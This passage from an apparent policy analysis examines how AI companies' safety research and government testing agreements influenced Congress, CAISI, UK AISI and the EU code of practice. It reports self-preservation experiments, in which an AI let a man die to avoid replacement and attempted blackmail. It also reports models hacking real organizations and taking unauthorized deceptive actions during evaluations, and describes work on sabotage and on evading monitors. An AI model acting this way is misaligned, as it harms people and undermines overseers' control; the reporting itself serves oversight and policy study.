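Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned Clark more sharply about Anthropic's research. He asked about a newer experiment in which an AI had the chance to let a man die to avoid being replaced, and pressed Clark until he agreed that the AI had done so. Krishnamoorthi had announced before Clark testified that he was writing a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values, so the testimony can't have prompted the bill. But he also mentioned that Clark had met with him before, and that earlier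 contact might have prompted it.

Clark first asked for stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He connected this to the blackmail experiment by arguing that American companies could manage such behavior at home but not in China. The connection is loose because the experiment showed nothing about chips. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Clark's request for a stronger federal capacity to test models, including for behavior like blackmail, followed much more directly from the research.

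After the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked Clark in writing which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Once members of Congress see a company as expert, they may consult it on subjects well outside its research, even though experiments on chatbots don't make anyone an authority on the laws of war.

At the hearing, Moulton also asked Clark about the ban on state laws. Clark said he would prefer a federal framework but wanted to keep the option of state action until there was one. Moulton hoped Clark's answer would influence his colleagues' votes.

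On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Before the vote, Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a shorter ban, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, and Cruz voted against his own proposal.

The reasons the senators gave had little to do with blackmail. According to IAPP, Blackburn complained that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on AI copies of people's voices and faces, while the states had acted. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who led the opposition, objected that the bill tied broadband money to the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists her work with state attorneys general and letters signed by hundreds of organizations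 and elected officials. Amodei's article may have helped defeat the ban, which could easily have failed without it.

### A hacking report that brought an invitation

The clearest case of a single piece of company work leading to an invitation to testify came in November 2025. In the middle of that month, Anthropic published a report on a cyberespionage campaign that used AI, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Amodei on November 26, asking him to testify about it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* also connected the report to another Anthropic official's upcoming Senate testimony.

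This research was on misuse, not alignment. It was valuable to the committee partly because Anthropic, as a company whose products people use, had records of what the hackers typed. A university laboratory without those records couldn't have written the same report, even with better researchers.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified before the Senate. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) introduced Anthropic first as a developer of reliable and interpretable AI and then as the fourth most valuable private company in the world, either of which gave senators a reason to listen.

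Much of the contact between companies and Congress happens in private. In February 2026, for example, Amodei met behind closed doors with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (Rabello, 2026). The meeting was about AI policy, but without a transcript we can't know whether Anthropic's research came up.

### Amodei's 2026 call for mandatory testing

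At a House roundtable in April 2026, many members worried about what Anthropic had disclosed about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

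Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, used Mythos as his main evidence for much stronger regulation. The essay appeared on June 10 together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic, which had several parts:

- A qualified outside body would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
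- The government could block or reverse a model's release if those risks were unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious safety incidents.

A government agency could do the testing, or private bodies could do it under government inspection. Amodei compared the system to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

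Mythos was strong evidence about only one of the four risks, cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. On loss of control, the risk most closely related to alignment, he was again asking readers to trust a forecast.

Amodei also explained why Anthropic had asked for less before. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, and the company supported transparency laws until the evidence improved. Anthropic's earlier requests don't quite fit this account. Amodei had asked senators for a testing regime in July 2023, and Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued for outside testing two years before Mythos. Mythos therefore gave the company better evidence for a policy it already favored.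 Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that the weaker measures "felt like all that was possible", so Anthropic's 2025 requests probably depended on politics at least as much as on its research.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of protecting its dominance or using fear as marketing. Two days later, the executive branch acted against Anthropic by restricting foreign access to two of its models.

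By July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on outside testing, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In Congress, Jay Obernolte and other members introduced bipartisan bills, including the FRONTIER Act, according to Fortune (2026). But Congress still had no consensus in September. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

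Anthropic had published a great deal of safety research by then, and its chief executive had just used some of it to make a detailed public case. Yet the Senate's main negotiations were moving toward an outcome the company didn't want. Its research record had helped it get a hearing, but evidently didn't let it control what Congress did next.

### Who gets to testify

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where Altman and Amodei appeared. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony, and they "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Leach argues that the witnesses shaped the senators' basic understanding of AI and made other ways of governing it sound impractical or even anti-American.

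Something similar may have happened with privacy. Leach cites Waldman, who looked at more than 15 Senate Commerce hearings between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives described privacy as giving users control, an idea that left their companies free to collect a lot of data.

Leach studied only one subcommittee, and other hearings had quite different witnesses. When a House Judiciary subcommittee discussed state AI laws in September 2025, it heard from two legal scholars and two people from think tanks, but nobody from an AI company, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Clark was one of three witnesses at the hearing on China.

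Companies can also get invitations to testify without doing safety research. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee heard from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All four asked for lighter regulation, according to the AiNews article *Top Tech CEOs Urge Congress to Ease AI Rules*. AMD and CoreWeave aren't known for studying whether models deceive people. Congress presumably invited them because they matter to the industry, and it might have invited Anthropic for the same reason.

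### What commenters cite to federal agencies

Tran and colleagues made the most careful count so far of the evidence in comments on American AI policy. They collected 40 dockets (the files agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 federal agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, along with near-identical letters from organized campaigns and files they couldn't use, which left 2,664. An appendix lists only 26 dockets in a regression that used all 2,664 comments, so the other 14 probably had no comments left.

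The researchers marked the citations in about a hundred comments by hand. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the citations from every comment, using separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. In the hand-marked comments, 80% to 82% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the marked citations. Errors of that size shouldn't matter much for comparing groups, unless the model missed more citations from some groups than from others.

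Tran and colleagues sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and more than half were websites. They used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for analyzing counts, to compare types of commenter. They controlled for comment length and accounted for similarities between comments from the same organization or in the same docket. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

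| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 times | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48 to 0.79 |

The gap was wider for research articles. Universities cited about eight times as many as businesses did, and civil society organizations cited more than three times as many as businesses. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with technical papers.

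Companies may be leaving some of this work to their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents as businesses did, but not significantly more research.

These results are hard to interpret for AI developers. "Business" in the study means any company that commented, so a bank or a retailer counts the same as OpenAI. AI companies also publish many safety results on their own sites, and the study would probably have counted a report hosted there as a website rather than as research, so it could have missed much of the most relevant safety work.

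Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organizations' work. About half of business comments did so at least once, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. The top 5% of commenters, 38 in all, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Of those 38, 13 were civil society organizations, 10 were businesses, 9 were universities and 6 were trade associations.

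When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers posted before peer review), compared with 49% for civil society organizations and 38.5% for universities. This is weak evidence that companies are slipping unchecked claims into the record, because the business figure rests on only 117 citations and preprints are normal in AI. Preprints made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited, and businesses were no more likely than others to use them after adjustment for comment length and differences between organizations. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but in their data universities did so far more, in 40% of the works they cited compared with 16% for businesses.

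The study measures what commenters supplied to agencies, not what agencies did with it. Many of the dockets haven't produced a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test.

Fewer studies count what policymakers themselves cite. Suh and Byrne, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Governments are evidently willing to use new research before peer review, which should help companies that publish quickly. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Furnas and colleagues, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cited mostly different science. Both sides cited only 5% of the papers. A company's paper may therefore reach mainly the party that already likes its conclusion. Neither finding shows how often policy documents cite safety papers from AI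 companies, which would be the most useful figure.

### Whether companies choose what lawmakers hear

A company decides which experiments to run, which results to publish and which of those to describe to Congress, so lawmakers could get a misleading picture even if every paper is accurate. For example, a company might publicize a danger that supports the policy it prefers and say little about one that would delay its next model.

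Research that makes a company look bad can still be useful to it. Some companies publish such research, and the usual defense is that a firm that wanted only flattering results wouldn't disclose that its best model had tried to blackmail someone. But the blackmail experiment made Claude look powerful as well as dangerous, and it made Anthropic look honest. Clark softened the damage by telling Congress that every major competitor's models did the same.

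The hacking incidents of 2026 are better evidence for the reply. On July 30 Anthropic revealed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within two weeks 51 House Democrats had signed letters to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed a similar incident. The letter to Anthropic, released by the Office of Rep. Casar, called for a full investigation, including into "Anthropic's culpability". That is hard to see as successful marketing. But a company has less choice about admitting to a break-in than about publishing an experiment, because the victim may find out anyway.

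In a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, the members complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained in its answers which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, or whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

A company that publishes embarrassing results shows that it doesn't hide everything, but outsiders still can't tell how much it leaves out. If companies had to register their safety tests in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials, lawmakers could at least see which results were missing.

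Amodei's proposals would also limit Anthropic's discretion, which counts against the idea that the company wants to control what lawmakers see. The transparency standard he supported in 2025 would still have let each developer write its own testing policy. His 2026 proposal would limit that discretion further, because someone outside the company would run the tests.

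## What government testing agreements show

American and British government scientists test some companies' models before public release. This testing exposes a company more than a Senate hearing does, because officials examine an unfinished product, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and may find faults the company missed. In return, the company gets free expert help and regular contact with people who advise governments on AI.

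### How an agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding and isn't legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

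Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson described both as "ongoing". NIST used the word "safety" throughout its 2024 announcement, but the 2026 announcement is about "security" and never uses the word "safety".

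The company generally gives the testers a model, often with some or all of its safeguards removed, because testers learn little from refusals about what the model could do for someone who got past them. The company may also share early versions of the safeguards and internal documents that explain them. In line with its remit, CAISI looks mainly for abilities that people could misuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

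The testers then tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do about it. NIST expects "voluntary product improvements", and neither of its announcements mentions any power to delay a release. The public learns about the findings only if the agency or the company publishes them. Companies usually do so in a system card, the document they release with a new model to describe its tests and known problems.

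By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small office. Some were of advanced models that companies hadn't yet released, but the total also includes tests done after release. NIST doesn't break the total down by company or report how many evaluations led a company to change anything.

UK AISI has had similar access. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere have broad memoranda with the British government that commit them to working with the institute. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with it, and Microsoft announced one on the same day as its American agreement. The two governments have also tested models together, beginning with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

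The UK AI Security Institute does much more on alignment than CAISI does. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including one that Anthropic hadn't yet released. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage safety research, and in July on how well companies' internal monitoring of their models withstands attack.

### What joint testing changed

The best evidence that access improves safety work comes from September 2025, when two companies and two governments published accounts of the same collaborations within two weeks of each other.

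Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the filters that detect attempts to misuse Claude. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters, and models with different levels of protection. The testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its filters, and one finding led it to redesign the underlying structure of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Companies don't usually redesign a system just to please a regulator, so that finding was probably serious.

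OpenAI's experience was similar. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the prototypes in response, and UK AISI tested them again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to make engineering fixes, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain its filters.

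The governments' accounts add little detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to the companies' posts. The governments confirm that the work took place, and they presumably did not object to the companies' descriptions of it. But everyone involved had a reason to call it a success, including CAISI, which had a new name and mission and needed companies to keep volunteering.

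In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed 40 times as long to get around the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. It still overrode the safeguards of every system it tested. The 40-fold increase covers only two models and one type of misuse, and the institute doesn't attribute it to joint testing. Companies were working on their safeguards anyway. OpenAI, for example, reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and some of those testers might have found the same problems.

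The 2025 accounts suggest that access made a difference. The testers found real faults, the companies fixed them, and both companies wrote that deeper access had made the testing more productive. OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI had used information and conditions no real attacker would have, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them.

Government scientists gave companies free labor under these agreements, the reverse of Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying, in which companies give free labor to overworked legislators. A testing agreement is therefore useful to a company even if it never affects a rule. It may also help with customers, since OpenAI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results. This means the five-link chain could work without favorable regulation, as long as companies put what they gain into more safety work. The accounts show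 that companies fixed what the testers found, but not whether they then hired more researchers.

Nearly all of the work in those accounts was about misuse and security. Some alignment research has come from the British side, partly by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. These included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

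The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Tests like these are informative partly because the safeguards are off, but in this case that also put outsiders at risk. The institute disclosed the incident itself, contacted the people affected and said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review what had happened. By late October it had published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and a new test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took similar actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. An outside laboratory could not have done that work without access to these models.

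### Rules that few people can read

In 2025, public results from government testing depended on the companies' consent and on governments' willingness to publish. In 2026, the American government became much less willing.

On May 11, six days after the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The removal was probably less sinister than it sounds, since NIST's site carries its own announcement of the agreements.

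President Trump had planned to sign a broad executive order on AI on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If so, those calls may have influenced federal testing policy more than nearly two years of joint testing did.

The narrower order that Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a new testing process. CAISI's parent body, NIST, would only advise them. The process has three main parts:

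- The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before it goes to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government choose those partners together.

The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. It also does not cover alignment, so a model could regularly deceive its developers and still fall outside the process if it was bad at hacking. For the companies, the most valuable part may be helping to decide which banks or utilities get a powerful model first, because this gives a company a say over its customers' competitors as well as its own product.

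Later in June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

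The center continued to publish some work. NIST lists later assessments of Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It lists no new evaluation of an American model. The public can therefore read government scientists' findings on Chinese competitors' models, but not on models from the five American companies that signed agreements. This suits those companies, though nobody has shown that they asked for it.

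In early August, the administration finished the testing framework that the order required, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It then reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

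Outsiders know about it from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers state-of-the-art closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the company's staff would have limited access to the model. This would burden the company, but it could also reduce the risk of a misaligned model doing damage inside the company before release.

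Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which looks like a mistake if the aim is to improve safety. UK AISI and CAISI were most useful in 2025 when they worked on early versions over several months. If testers get at most 30 days with a nearly finished model and find a deep flaw, the company has to choose between a quick patch and an expensive delay.

Smaller developers had a different complaint. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, although Forlini reports that various smaller companies attended the day's meeting. The framework also appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of these models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others say that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up,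 because they would face fewer obstacles.

Which effect is larger depends on whether customers treat a government review as an endorsement, and in August it was too early to know. The framework is suggestive but incomplete evidence of regulatory capture. The largest companies saw rules that others couldn't read, and those rules may favor their kind of product. But the government had its own reasons for secrecy, including the classified tests, and it isn't clear which parts of the framework any company requested. Keeping the text secret also makes the accusation of capture very hard to test, which is a problem for honest companies as well as their critics.

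### Who the testers answer to

A testing body can reassure the public only if it is free to report bad news, and CAISI's position weakened steadily during 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST director Arvind Raman also became CAISI's acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

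In an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the departures, the missing documents and the blocked reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By November the center still had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former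 officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that political appointees would alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

Both could happen. But if the center's scientists answer to political staff, a company that wants good treatment has more reason to please the staff than to impress the scientists. Good safety research is a decent way to impress scientists, but it may not work as well on a White House adviser.

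CAISI already had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested two Anthropic models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, and that its results had little effect on the decision. Transformer also found that the system cards for those models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have given the companies findings that they kept private, but UK AISI also has more than three times its staff and about six to eight times its funding, depending on whether one counts a temporary loan to CAISI.

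A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may value the help it got in 2025, and it may also prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator that can refuse approval. Either motive would explain the request, so OpenAI's position on mandatory testing would be better evidence of what it wants.

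The US institute, the weaker of the two, then got priority. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "Because they're American companies" and that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

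Anthropic appears to have complied, since it didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Washington had asked only for a delay, and UK AISI published its simulation tests of GPT-6 Astra days later, so it hadn't lost all access to American models. But the delay could keep the more experienced testers away from a model during the weeks when their findings would be most useful. UK AISI had worked closely and by all accounts productively with Anthropic for more than a year, and that goodwill evidently counted for less than Washington's request.

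### Whether access followed research or powerful models

The dates of government testing agreements don't fit very well with the idea that alignment research earns companies access. If it did, companies with the best research records should have got agreements first, and those with weak records should have struggled to get them.

| Company | US agreement announced | Arrangement with Britain |
|---|---|---|
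| Anthropic | August 2024 | Memorandum; joint pre-release test published November 2024 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Memorandum; joint pre-release test published December 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research partnership, expanded December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Research partnership, May 2026 |
| xAI | May 2026 | None among UK AISI's announcements |
| Cohere | None in NIST's two announcements | Memorandum by December 2025 |

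OpenAI and Anthropic each had strong models and well-known safety research in 2024, so either the models or the research could explain their agreements. Google DeepMind's case is more informative. It had published alignment research for years, but its American agreement came 20 months after theirs, on the same day as agreements with Microsoft and xAI, which had published much less. Google may have hesitated, since a company has to agree to testing. But xAI's agreement is hard to explain as a reward for alignment research.

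The companies' powerful models explain the agreements more simply than their safety research does. The American government wanted to know how the strongest systems could affect national security, and only the companies that had those systems could show it. The May agreements also came about a month after Anthropic disclosed how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, when officials were already worried about such models. Officials with that worry would want to test xAI's best model whether or not xAI had ever published a paper on alignment, and a poor research record would, if anything, be a reason to test it sooner.

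Cohere doesn't fit either explanation, because it isn't known for alignment research or for building the most powerful models. The British memoranda cover more than testing, so Britain may have wanted Cohere's business or investment.

The May agreements also fit the theory of voluntary restraint. According to Axios, CAISI announced them a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring developers to get clearance before releasing new models. Companies would then have had good reason to show that voluntary testing worked, and the June order did rule out mandatory clearance. But negotiations probably began before those reports, so the timing may be a coincidence.

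Now that five of the leading American developers have signed testing agreements, officials can't learn much from a signature about which companies are careful. In the signaling model, a careless company stays away only if taking part would harm it too much. A careless company has little to fear from these agreements, because they aren't binding, the company decides which problems to fix, and the American testers have published nothing new about American models since June. Publishing the results would make signing riskier for careless companies and therefore more informative, but some companies might then refuse to sign, and the government can't force them to.

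Alignment research may matter more after a company has signed a testing agreement. UK AISI has run alignment tests on several of Anthropic's models, and its partnership with Google DeepMind includes joint research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. AISI's announcement of its Microsoft partnership mentions dangerous abilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, but not alignment. One reason could be that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have large alignment teams, and government researchers who want to study alignment need somebody at the company to work with. That would give a company a modest reason to keep such a team, at least while its government partner wants to study alignment. So far, the interested government is mostly Britain's, which now has to wait for access to new American models.

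## How company safety practice entered the EU code and US laws

A company that signs a testing agreement can still ignore what the testers find, but it is harder to ignore a law or the EU code of practice. A company that signs the code and then breaks it will struggle to show that it complies with the AI Act. Because laws and codes go through drafts, we can sometimes see what companies asked for, what they got, and which of their own practices became requirements for everyone.

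### Drafting the EU code

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose AI providers in broad terms and leaves most of the detail to the code. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it. They chaired four working groups on transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models), technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has long warned about AI risk, chaired the group on technical measures.

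*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people and organizations from industry, civil society and academia took part in drafting the code. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

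Companies that build general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, investigated these workshops with the German group LobbyControl, using interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. They published the results in April 2025, while the chairs were still working on the final text.

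According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, 15 of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops, nearly half the total, were from the United States, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 other organizations had no access to those workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, these organizations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. They could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

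The Commission and its AI Office did not reply to the two groups before publication. In the study, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gives the best defense of the arrangement, saying it could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission did so while giving model providers direct access. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

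The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Another firm belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the big American providers, and the third, a think tank, had those providers as paying members. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarized written comments before the drafters saw them, which would have given the consultants some influence over what the drafters noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't necessarily a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

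Corporate Europe Observatory exists to criticize corporate lobbying, and many of its sources were anonymous, so its account is probably not the most charitable. But the separate workshops aren't in serious dispute, and Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

The link between safety research and that access is much less clear. Apple and Amazon aren't known for alignment research, yet they were on the same list as Anthropic. Companies seem to have got into the workshops because they built the models that the code would cover. Unlike campaign groups, they could also threaten not to sign, which gave them bargaining power whether or not officials trusted them. Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and a civil society representative told the investigators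 that the code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures.

### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change that companies asked for and got was in the list of systemic risks. The second draft separated risks that providers had to assess and reduce, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" into the weaker category. Their requests used identical words, so they had either coordinated or copied the same source. The drafters moved discrimination to the weaker category in the third draft.

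Evidence like this is usually missing from arguments about corporate influence, though it doesn't prove that the request caused the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters had their own reason, which was that developers can't know all the ways other businesses will use their models, so those businesses should answer for uses that violate human rights. The drafters' position has some merit, because a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one can, so discrimination doesn't fit well in a list of dangers specific to the most advanced systems. But a developer is often the only party that can fix a bias in the model itself.

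Human rights groups and some members of the European Parliament objected, and the final code partly reversed the change. Its list of named risks still leaves out fundamental rights, but providers must also list other risks that could be systemic. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

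Four risks stayed on the mandatory list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the risks that leading companies already covered in their frontier safety frameworks. Manipulation is a weaker match. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its own framework in April 2025, but the drafters kept manipulation in the code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no company request to remove loss of control, the risk closest to alignment.

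Companies pushed back on external evaluation, though less forcefully than on copyright, according to a source in the same study. The drafters kept the requirement. Under the final code, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, with two main exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is generous to companies but realistic, because few organizations could do the work in 2025.

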